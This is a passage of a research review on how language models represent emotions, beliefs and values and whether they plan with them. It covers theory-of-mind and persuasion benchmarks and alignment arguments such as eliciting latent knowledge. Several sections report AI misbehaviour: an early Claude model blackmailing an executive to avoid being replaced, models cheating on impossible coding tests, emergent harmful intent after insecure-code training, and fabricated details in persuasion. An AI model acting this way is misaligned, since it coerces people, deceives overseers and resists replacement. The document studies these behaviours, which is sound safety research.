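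The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg increased activity along the "terrified" vector, although the user sounded just as happy. In this case the vector reflected the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood.

The two main dimensions of the vectors correlate with people's ratings of how pleasant (0.81) and how intense (0.66) emotions are. They account for only 26% and 15% of the variation between vectors, so a model reduced to them would lose more than half of that variation.

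The researchers also steered the model by adding the vectors to its activity. In one test, an assistant reads in company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical size of the activity, increased the rate to 72%, and subtracting the vector reduced it to 0%. In programming tasks with impossible tests, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the same vector was strongly subtracted to about 70% when it was strongly added.

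Some effects would have been hard to guess from the names of the emotions. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. A little anger increased it, but a lot of anger made the assistant expose the affair to the whole company, so it no longer had a secret to use for blackmail.

A planner needs to know about the emotions of the person it is dealing with. Sofroniew and colleagues studied how a language model represents emotions, using dialogues in which the two speakers felt different ones. They found one set of directions in the model's activations for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. The same directions worked for a human and an assistant as for any two named characters, so the model doesn't seem to have a special representation of the user's emotions. The directions for the other speaker also seem to include how the current speaker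 might react.

When the text mentions a person again, the model retrieves that person's emotion from earlier in the text, which is efficient for writing the next sentence. The researchers found no signal that tracks the emotion continuously. The blackmail and cheating experiments are indirect evidence for the manager's purposes. In them, the researchers steered vectors that mostly match the current speaker's emotions, so the results show how emotion representations affect what the assistant does, not whether the model can predict how a message will change the engineer's mood.

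Similar vectors exist in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated part of the work and found correlations with pleasantness of 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters scored the emotional tone of steered text on a ten-point scale. The average score was 7.29 for text steered towards positive emotions and 1.08 for text steered towards negative ones. Steering also made the text less coherent, especially steering towards anger.

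### Traits and the persona selection model

Personality traits also have directions in a model's activity. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses several studies from 2025. Chen and colleagues found directions for "evil", flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these directions to a model's activity produces the corresponding trait. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training on certain kinds of bad behaviour. It also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", with helpful, professional characters near one end, which existed in models before they were trained to be assistants.

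Marks and colleagues use these results to support a general account of AI assistants. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to simulate many kinds of character, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Further training selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. When a user asks a question, the model predicts what the Assistant would reply.

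If this account is right, an assistant can use a lot of psychology without searching through possible actions. Suppose the manager asks for a message to the engineer, and the model writes what a tactful colleague would write. Tactful people have learned from experience which ways of giving bad news go well, and the model has learned from their writing, so it can write a considerate message without predicting the engineer's reply or comparing drafts. This resembles habit as Ho, Saxe and Cushman describe it. It is more flexible, because the model can also estimate what a tactful colleague would say in a new situation, but the message will still tend to be typical.

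The main behavioural evidence comes from surprising effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, also begin to express a wish to harm people. The persona selection model explains this as a change in which character the training suggests. In an invented example, a model starts with a 95% chance that the Assistant is well-meaning and a 5% chance that it is malicious. A well-meaning assistant would insert a security hole unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of this, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is

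(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 72%.

If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would be about equally likely to write it, so the chance would stay near 5%. Training on requested insecure code does avoid the wider change in behaviour. Real training isn't exactly this kind of calculation, and Marks and colleagues think a strict version of the comparison goes too far.

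Other evidence is that assistants sometimes write about themselves as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why people crave sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer. It seems more likely that assistants retain this behaviour from simulating people than that they learn it in later training. The emotion vectors also fit this account, since researchers derived them from stories about other characters and then used them to change the Assistant's behaviour.

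Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything the system does. At one extreme, the underlying model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters. In between, training might add a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged could learn to pick the character each user finds most engaging, even if none of the characters has that aim. This would still be a search, but over a short list of characters instead of an enormous number of possible messages.

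One experiment counts against the simplest version of the neutral simulator view. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model continued the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Before assistant training, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many versions of the test. The preferences learned in later training therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues think that several of the rival views can explain this. They also expect that much longer training after the first stage could make the account less accurate, although they had not noticed this during 2025.

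The evidence that assistants reuse representations of people is stronger than the evidence that a single character governs their behaviour. Marks and colleagues attribute many strange mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a model simulating its character badly. They may be right, but this explanation makes it hard to find behaviour that would count against the theory. They also point out that representations reused from the first stage of training may be easier for researchers to interpret.

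### How compact these representations are

The table compares the parts of each model that researchers changed.

| What the model represents | Study | Models changed | Size of the part | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which drink a character believes is in a container | Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B, Qwen2.5-14B | A small subspace at each step, measured in Llama-3-70B | Predicted answer in all 80 tests of the final step |
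| Whether a belief is out of date | Sahin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 22 of 1,920 attention heads | Log odds of the alternative answer shift by 20.9 |
| The colour a character believes a cup to be | Steele and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B | 8 dimensions | Full control of the colour in the answer |
| An emotion | Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 direction | Blackmail rises from 22% to 72% |

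These parts are small, but the studies asked only narrow questions. Steele and colleagues found that the subspaces for stated and inferred beliefs share a core of about three dimensions. Their main tests used four colours, and three dimensions are just enough to place four points at equal distances from each other. The size of the core may therefore reflect the number of possible answers rather than how compactly the model represents Anna. A description of the engineer would have to cover many beliefs at once, what he wants, and how his beliefs and wants affect what he does.

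The method does seem compact, because the model can use the same labels and lookups for any character, object or drink, much as the Sokoban network applies the same weights at every square. The method also appears in models from different companies, which supports the convergence claim, although these models have similar designs and learned from similar text.

Prakash and colleagues found signs that Llama-3-70B follows the same steps on stories from another collection, BigToM, but the subspaces were very different. Anyone who wanted to read or change the model's beliefs about the engineer might have to find the right directions again for each kind of text. This may not be a problem for the model, since its later layers can use both sets of directions.

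### Whether a direction is the concept or a correlate

A probe might detect something that merely accompanies a belief or emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt. It was right 76% of the time even when the character hid the emotion, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

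Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the activity at the colour words in the texts about Anna's cup. It could tell with 100% accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about her belief or the one about reality. However, the subspace that controlled the colour in the answer affected answers about her belief and answers about reality almost equally. A probe can therefore separate belief from fact perfectly even when the subspace that controls the answer doesn't separate them.

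The best reply is to intervene on the model, as researchers did with the Othello network. Intervening can still mislead, because a flexible enough search may find a direction that controls the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it. Steele and colleagues therefore also removed the selecting subspaces during ordinary processing, and the model could no longer separate belief from fact. Removing random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

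That is strong evidence that the model uses the subspace, but our name for it may still be wrong. If Sahin and colleagues had tested only stories about people, their 22 heads would have looked like a representation of false belief. The tests with photographs and Python code showed that the heads do something more general. Researchers can only find this out by testing cases where either the concept or its likely correlates are present without the other.

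A planner could use a correlate of a belief, as long as it responds to the planner's actions in the same way as the belief itself. Beliefs and photographs differ in this respect, because a text message can correct Alice's belief about the truck, but the photograph will still show Elm Avenue. Steele and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini changed its answer about a character's belief in 91% of cases when the character saw somebody repaint the object, and changed it back whenever the text then restated the original belief. They measured only the model's answers in this test, not the mechanism behind them. Sahin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the heads they studied update correctly when a character receives a series of new messages, which is what the manager is trying to plan for.

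## Tests of whether models act on what they know about people

A model may represent Alice's out-of-date belief accurately and still choose an action that makes sense only if she knows the truth. Researchers can check for this by asking the model what somebody believes, then giving it a task that it can do reliably only by using the answer. If the model answers well but acts poorly, that would suggest it has the information but doesn't plan with it.

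### Saying what Mary knows and predicting what she does

The best-known test of this kind is *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories that language models wrote and people checked. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. The model answers three questions: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould, will she pay for the can or report the mould, and, if she paid, was that reasonable? Guessing would score 50% on each question.

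| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o scored 15.3%, far worse than guessing, so it seems to have judged Mary as if she could see into the can.

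Reminding a model of its own answer about what the person knows helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. Telling models to think step by step helped less, because they could reason at length without considering what the person knew. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance, although the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake.

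The person in a SimpleToM story is always unaware, which is a weakness of the test because a model that leans towards answering "not aware" will do well on the knowledge question without understanding the story. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested, scored 91.8% on that question while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The results are also getting old, since the newest model in the study, GPT-5, came out in August 2025.

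Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, define the gap as

Δ = accuracy on questions about mental states − accuracy on questions that require using them.

One study measured a gap of 71.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM. Gu and colleagues' scores for the same model imply a gap of about 42 points, so its size depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. The gap isn't universal either, since Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 points better on the applied questions in a test of how mental states change over time.

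Saxena and colleagues considered whether models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to behaviour, or have the relevant knowledge but don't reliably apply it. A reminder raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, which suggests that much of the problem is failing to apply knowledge it has. An answered question from the same kind of story raised accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. Both scores should have risen if the example had taught Llama to reason from Mary's ignorance, so it may only have taught the model which kind of answer to pick.

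Asking about the same beliefs in several formats is another way to check whether a model has one consistent picture of who knows what. FANToM, a 2023 test, does this with group conversations in which people come and go. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, describes a rerun on 174 of FANToM's 870 sets of questions. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in 67.4% of the sets, compared with 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5% for people. Models did better when the question supplied the possible answers than when they had to list everyone who knew something. Flaws in the test may explain some of the remaining errors. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as Elena, so it is unclear what he thinks she knows.

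### Choosing whether to tell, ask or pass

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) had models play a game instead of answering questions about what a person will do. The model and a teammate, B, play against C and D. The model reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers, then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can tell another player what is in a container or ask one, either of which deducts half a point, or it can pass without losing points.

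If B left the room before somebody replaced the apple in the bag with a ball, telling B about the ball loses half a point but gains a whole one. If B saw the swap, telling B loses half a point and gains nothing. Ackerman balanced the cases so that always choosing the same action would be right half the time, which avoids the weakness of SimpleToM.

Without written reasoning, every model older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, although some of the newest models matched people at judging what other players knew. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect. The human comparison group was only ten people, recruited through channels related to AI alignment, so its results mainly show that people can play the game.

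Ackerman then tested some of the more capable models in two other ways, again without written reasoning. In one, they read the usual description but only had to answer a question about who knew or believed what. In the other, they received a list of what each player knew and had to choose an action.

| What the model has to judge | Acts after reading the description | Answers a question about it | Acts after reading the list |
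|---|---|---|---|
| Whether B knows what is in the container | 89.3% | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| What B believes, when the belief may be true or false | 64.3% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| Whether the model itself knows | 53.2% | 61.5% | 91.9% |

The middle row shows the gap most clearly. The models could say what B believed, and they could choose the right action when told what B believed, but they often failed when they had to work out the belief and act on it in one step. The comparison isn't perfect, because the questions in that row covered only false beliefs. Many of the wrong actions involved telling B something B already believed correctly, so a general tendency to share information could explain part of the gap.

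There is also some evidence that the successful models were tracking beliefs. Their scores fell when the description included more changes in what players believed, as we would expect if the models had to update a record of each player's beliefs. Adding irrelevant events made little consistent difference.

The bottom row matters for planning because a planner has to notice when it needs more information. When the description ended with the model's own character outside the room and others still inside, the contents might have changed, so the model should have asked B. No model did much better than chance at this without written reasoning, but several recent models matched people when they used it.

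### Arranging what somebody will believe

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to make a character hold a particular belief. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. The model can move people and objects between rooms but can't persuade anyone by talking, so it has to control what Liam sees. Harder tasks combine up to three goals or involve beliefs about beliefs. The researchers used 120 goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, for 600 tasks in all.

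GPT-5 succeeded at about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. The participants had already passed two simple tasks of the same kind, so they weren't a random sample. Their scores varied less between settings than any model's.

Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story where the goal had been reached and had to say where everything was and what everyone believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer questions. At that ratio, a model that passed 90% of the question versions would pass just over half of the action versions. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, so for the strongest model the gap between stating what people believe and getting them to believe it had largely closed, at least in a small world with six kinds of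 action.

This is close to full planning, but the characters act only when the model moves them, and the model can work out everything they believe from what they have seen. The manager's position is harder because the engineer may have heard rumours, and the manager doesn't know which ones.

### Persuading a target whose beliefs are hidden

The game MindGames tests whether a persuader can find out what someone knows and wants, then use that to persuade them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced the game and found that OpenAI's o1-preview beat people when it could see the target's beliefs and wishes but did worse when it couldn't. Moore, Cooper and colleagues followed up with three experiments on o3, a later OpenAI model, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026).

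The persuader and the target discuss three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target is missing four facts and initially prefers, say, proposal C. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose A. But a target who learned all four would choose B, so the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others.

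In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and which effects the target likes or dislikes. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask the target for this information.

The target in the first experiment was a program. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and always chose the best proposal according to its assigned preferences and the facts it had. Eloquence had no effect on it. Moore and colleagues worked out how often a persuader would win by revealing n facts at random, with repeats allowed. It has to reveal both of the helpful facts and neither of two harmful ones, which gives

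P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance of then hitting both helpful ones. The best choice of n is 6, which gives a 7.5% chance of winning.

In the second experiment, the targets were people playing a role with assigned preferences. In the third, they were people with their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table gives the percentage of games that each persuader won.

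| Target | o3, hidden | Human, hidden | o3, revealed | Human, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 did excellently against the program when it could see the target's beliefs and wishes, but no better than chance when it couldn't. People did about equally well in both conditions. They were far from perfect, though a few won all their games.

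In the hidden condition, o3 revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game on average, while people revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. By the formula, revealing five facts at random would win 7.4% of games, close to o3's actual result. Revealing two or three at random would win 2% to 5%. People won 29%, so their success must have come largely from choosing the right facts.

o3 did ask questions, but in one published game it opened with several facts in favour of its proposal and only later learned that the target disliked all the effects those facts described. The program retains every fact it is given, so a persuader that reveals the wrong one early can't undo the damage by asking good questions later.

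Moore and colleagues think that people used a causal model of the target, while o3 relied on learned associations between situations and persuasive moves. They accept that the results could also reflect trouble with planning over several steps, poor tracking of what o3 had learned, or the program's unhelpful style of conversation. The revealed condition gives some reason to doubt that o3 was only repeating familiar arguments. The program's preferences were random and could include an aversion to better results for students, in which case stock arguments about education would backfire. o3 still won 65% of the games in this condition, so it seems to have been able to use an unusual description of a target when it had one.

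### Why people were easier to persuade

When the targets were people, o3 no longer did worse than human persuaders in the hidden condition. Its leads there (51% to 34%, and 43% to 37%) could be due to chance, but it clearly did better than they did in the revealed condition. When the target was a person playing a role, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still won about half of those games.

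To check whether the persuader had still found the right facts, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after the same conversations. The program would have chosen the persuader's proposal in 2% of the second experiment's hidden games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Most of the success therefore came from something other than revealing the two crucial facts.

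Given the facts they had, the targets almost never chose worse than the program, and 19% of the time their choices turned out better. One reason is that the program stuck with its original choice when two proposals seemed equally good, whereas a person might go along with the persuader. People also volunteered what they knew and wanted. In the third experiment, persuaders could change how much people cared about each effect. In one of those conversations, o3 supplied details not among the nine facts, such as a 2% share of revenue for restoring kelp and coral.

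The third experiment is the weakest. The researchers excluded 224 of its 422 games because the target's first choice didn't match the preferences in the survey, and the 94% in the table is 17 games out of 18. When they relaxed the exclusions, the difference between o3's hidden and revealed results was no longer statistically significant, but o3's lead over people in the revealed condition remained.

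OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it is now several generations old, so its 6% score is weak evidence of how current models would do in the same game. Ackerman's results give some reason to expect an improvement, since several recent models could tell when they needed to ask a teammate for information. But Ackerman's game called for a single question at an obvious moment, whereas the persuader in MindGames has to ask several questions and hold back its arguments until it has the answers.

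### Large persuasion trials

Tailoring messages to individuals has so far added little to ordinary political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

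The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.76 points compared with a control group, and GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.51 points. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Conversations were also more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5.

The table shows how much different changes added.

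| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Instructing it to emphasise facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Selecting replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 |
| Selecting replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.63 |

The information about participants included their starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. No method of using it added more than one point. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points. This is a correlation across different instructions to the models, so the claims may not have caused the increase. If they did, knowing about the participant had about the same effect as one or two more claims. The changes that made models more persuasive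 also tended to make their claims less accurate.

However, the 0.43 points measure only the value of information supplied in advance. Every model could also learn about the participant during the conversation and adjust its replies. This may explain some of the advantage of conversations over written messages, although a conversation also has room for more facts.

Selecting replies is the closest thing to planning in these experiments. A second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's opinion, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This helped the commercial models much less than the open ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar for selection to make much difference. The manager could face the same problem when choosing between a model's drafts.

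Another reason tailoring added so little could be that models predict individuals poorly. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best accuracy was 32.4% for predicting a person's response from demographic details, 43.1% for predicting the next response in a sequence, and 49.0% for filling in a missing one. Some of this error is surely unavoidable.

Later work compares models with skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now ahead of them too.

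### Results that would tell the explanations apart

A model's success at persuasion may come only from habit or from imitating how persuasive people write. Researchers can test for this by swapping the targets. Suppose a model writes a message for each of 100 people, and researchers send each message both to its intended reader and to someone with different beliefs and wishes. If the messages succeed 50% of the time with both groups, the model's success doesn't depend on knowing the individual. If they succeed 50% of the time with the intended readers and 20% with the others, 30 percentage points of the success come from the match between message and person.

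Even a good match needn't involve a compact model, since the persuader might have learned a separate response for each familiar type of person. Researchers could check by changing one of the person's beliefs or wishes at a time, including in ways that create combinations rare in ordinary text, such as a teacher who wants students to do worse. A model that works from separate beliefs and wishes should change its message correctly each time, while one that relies on a large collection of learned responses should fail more often as the combinations become less familiar.

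A failure like o3's in the hidden condition could also have more than one cause. Researchers could give o3 the questions and answers from a successful human game, up to the point where the human began revealing facts, and let it play from there. If it then won about 65% of games, as it did in the revealed condition, its original problem would have been gathering information at the right time. If it still won only 6%, they could ask it what the target knew and wanted just before it revealed a fact. Wrong answers would mean that it had failed to extract or remember the information. If it answered correctly but then revealed the wrong facts, it would be showing the gap that SimpleToM was built to measure.

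Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could remove its representation of the target's beliefs while the model plays, as Steele and colleagues did for simple questions about a cup. If the model plans with that representation, it should then choose facts less well but write equally fluent messages.

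## What safety arguments assume about shared and compact concepts

Some researchers hope that an AI will plan with its representation of what people want, either because training leads it to or because somebody edits it to. They assume that the AI shares this concept with us and, usually less openly, that the concept is compact enough to find and use. A well-known argument that a powerful AI would deceive its overseers needs only the assumption about compactness.

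### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* asks whether ordinary training could produce an AI that pursues human values without anybody solving the problem deliberately. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A network trained to predict the world will have a concept of human values (sharing).
2. The concept will have a simple form inside the network, such as a single direction in its activity (compactness).
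3. When people later train the network on examples of what they want, it will score well by using this concept, and will go on using it.
4. The network will therefore pursue human values.

Wentworth gave the first two premises a 70% chance of both being true, and the third a 10% to 20% chance if they are. Multiplying these gives 7% to 14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10%. He put the chance of success in the long run at perhaps half that, because people would have to rely on this AI to help align its successors without any sure way to tell whether it was aligned itself.

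The argument needs the second premise because a model can contain all the information about something without making it easy to pick out. A simulation of every molecule in a crowd would predict whatever the people did because of their values, but nobody could use those values as a target without first working out which patterns of molecules they correspond to. Trees would also be hard to pick out in such a simulation of a forest, yet trained networks often have a single neuron or direction for them. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction. He expects values to be a property of people much as a branching pattern is a property of a tree.

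In a later comment, he raised the 70% to at least 85%, but explained that the figure referred to the things people care about. He was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction. A model could have excellent concepts of the engineer's family, reputation and free time, but no single concept of how he would trade one against another.

The third premise is the weakest. Any set of examples reflects values imperfectly, and training favours whatever predicts the examples best, including their mistakes. Wentworth hoped that the examples might be accurate enough to steer the network towards its concept of values, but too noisy for it to learn how people had produced them. He said that no level of noise might meet both conditions. Trying different training methods and discarding the bad ones would not solve this, because it would select for systems that look aligned, whether or not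 they are.

### Translating what a model knows, or simulating people

The same difficulty arises when we only want a model to answer questions. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to give answers that match what it has learned, even where people couldn't tell that an answer was wrong. Suppose a network called the predictor has learned to predict the images from a camera pointed at a garden. We train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer "Is there a real tree in the garden?" People provide the training answers by looking at the images.

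One night, somebody cuts down the tree and puts up a perfect papier-mâché copy. The predictor represents the swap because the copy will sag in the rain. The reporter may have learned to do either of two things:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor knows about the tree and puts it into words, so it answers no.
- A human simulator works out what a person looking at the picture would believe, so it answers yes.

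The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so those examples can't show which one we have. Which one we get from training depends partly on which is simpler.

In an invented example, people label 10,000 scenes, and fakes fool them in 20. The simulator matches every label, while the translator gets 20 "wrong" by telling the truth. Suppose training chooses whichever reporter has the shorter description, counting a list of its exceptions. Specifying which 20 of the 10,000 labels are exceptions takes

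log₂(10,000! / (20! · 9,980!)) ≈ 205 bits,

so training chooses the translator only if its own description is more than 205 bits shorter than the simulator's.

Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example helps explain Wentworth's window. Each systematic mistake in the labels favours the simulator by roughly ten bits. Random mistakes don't favour it, because it can't predict them either. If simulating people took 500 bits more than translating, 57 systematic mistakes in 10,000 labels would make the simulator the better choice. Collecting more labels of the same kind would make this worse, because the number of systematic mistakes would grow too.

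Gao (2023) argues in *Some thoughts on human abstractions* that training on human text also favours the wrong concept. People use some process to decide whether a thing is a tree, and a good fake can fool it. A model that predicts people needs to represent this process, because it determines what they will say and do when they see the fake. But people are trying to judge something else, perhaps what they would conclude after studying as much biology as they liked. That conclusion is less useful for predicting their behaviour, and it may not be well defined, since their views might never settle.

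Gao had hoped that language models would learn human values from text and that someone could then have a planner pursue those values. But a planner searching for whatever people judge to be good will also find things that fool them into judging them good. If the manager told an AI to get a cheerful reply from the engineer, it might find a message that made the engineer feel obliged to sound cheerful.

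This is an objection to the sharing premise, because the concept that the model shares with us may be the one that can be fooled. A commenter on a later post by Wentworth gave a reason to expect the model to learn the other concept too. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem makes it easier to predict the errors students will make. Likewise, a model might more easily predict people's failed attempts to describe what they value if it knew what they were trying to describe. This seems right for trees, since somebody often discovers the fake later and writes about it. It is less convincing for values, because people may never agree on a correction.

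Gao discusses Collin Burns's argument that a direct translator should have a fairly short description, because a fairly short list of correct answers to questions people can't answer would distinguish it from a human simulator. Gao accepts that this may be right, but points out that a short description can require an enormous amount of computation. A perfect chess program, for example, takes only a few lines to write but would take far too long to choose a move. The translator might therefore still be very large as a neural network, and training that never required it would not favor learning it.

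Gao's remaining optimism in 2023 came largely from the possibility that concepts such as "actually a tree" might help the AI make its own predictions, or be easy to derive from concepts that do. But Gao expected an AI's concepts to move further from ours as it became more capable. A commenter suggested that the foolable concept might be good enough for an AI that doesn't optimise very hard and helps to build a safer successor. Gao found this plausible and said the argument was about extremely superhuman systems.

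### Pointing the search at a concept

If training can't be trusted to select the right concept, researchers might select it themselves. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the AI's concept of what they want it to pursue, find the process it uses to search for plans, and edit that process so that it searches for plans that achieve the concept. The argument needs these premises:

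1. The AI has a suitable concept, or has other concepts from which researchers can build one (sharing).
2. The target is short enough, when written in the AI's concepts, for researchers to specify it accurately (compactness).
3. The AI has a general search process that can take on a new target and still plan well (compactness, because the search needs quick estimates of how each action affects the new target).

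If all three hold, researchers with good enough tools can choose the AI's goal directly. They no longer have to worry that training gave it a different goal from the one they rewarded.

Researchers still have to choose a good target. Wentworth guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values". He also thought that researchers might need to reset the target repeatedly during training to stop a partly formed search from pursuing something else. He didn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Gao adds that choosing between "tree" and "looks like a tree" inside the network raises the same supervision problem as before.

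The third premise drew the most detailed objections in the discussion of the post. One commenter pointed out that a model limited to 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans. It may compare ten plans, or a million, which means that much of its ability lies in how it comes up with them. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb for judging whether a move helps to win. If somebody changed its goal to one about how many pawns it has, the search would still run, but those rules would be of little help and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Similarly, an AI could have a good concept of human values but be unable to estimate how its actions would affect them in the long run.

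State abstraction can cause the same problem. If the only reward in a grid is at the top, a planner might merge the cells in each row into a single state. It then can't plan a route to the left-hand column, because its simplified model doesn't distinguish moving left from moving right. Information about columns may still exist elsewhere in the system, but the planner would have to build a new simplified model before it could use it.

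Wentworth answered that a general search can generate many of its own rules of thumb. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls reduces the problem to straight-line distance, which is a useful guide for any start and finish. He also argued that people retarget their own search all the time. In a single job, one of his acquaintances had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, arranged international shipping for books and organised April Fools' jokes.

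These examples show that some searches can accept new goals, but a person given a new errand mostly uses skills they already have. Nobody has shown that a trained network can plan as well for "what the user intends" as for the goal it was trained on. The closest experiment is the one in Sokoban, where researchers edited an agent's plan to send it along a longer route, but its goal was still to push boxes onto targets.

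### Whether understanding reaches the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that we know how to connect an AI's understanding of values to its planning. In a 2023 podcast, published as *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he agreed that an AI trained on human text probably understands some things about people. He saw a "distant glimmer of hope" that this would let us point to human values inside the AI's knowledge.

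Yudkowsky argued that the simplest theory that predicts people's decisions need not have a separate part for the morality they would endorse on reflection. An alien scientist could explain human behaviour, including people's hopes and fears, without singling that part out. Even if we found it, he saw no obvious way to make it control the AI's planning. The first problem is about compactness, because values may not form a distinct part of the model. The second would remain even if values were a single direction. Yudkowsky thought researchers should begin with something much simpler than human values, such as getting a powerful AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cells without destroying the world.

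A commenter on the transcript replied that language models may already make the connection by playing characters. A character plans and acts through what it says and does, so choosing a humane character brings the model's understanding of humaneness into its plans. Marks and colleagues later developed a related idea in the persona selection model. The commenter compared choosing a character to ignorant, imprecise brain surgery on superhuman patients, and thought it might still succeed, but worried mainly that the patients would grow up to be brain surgeons themselves.

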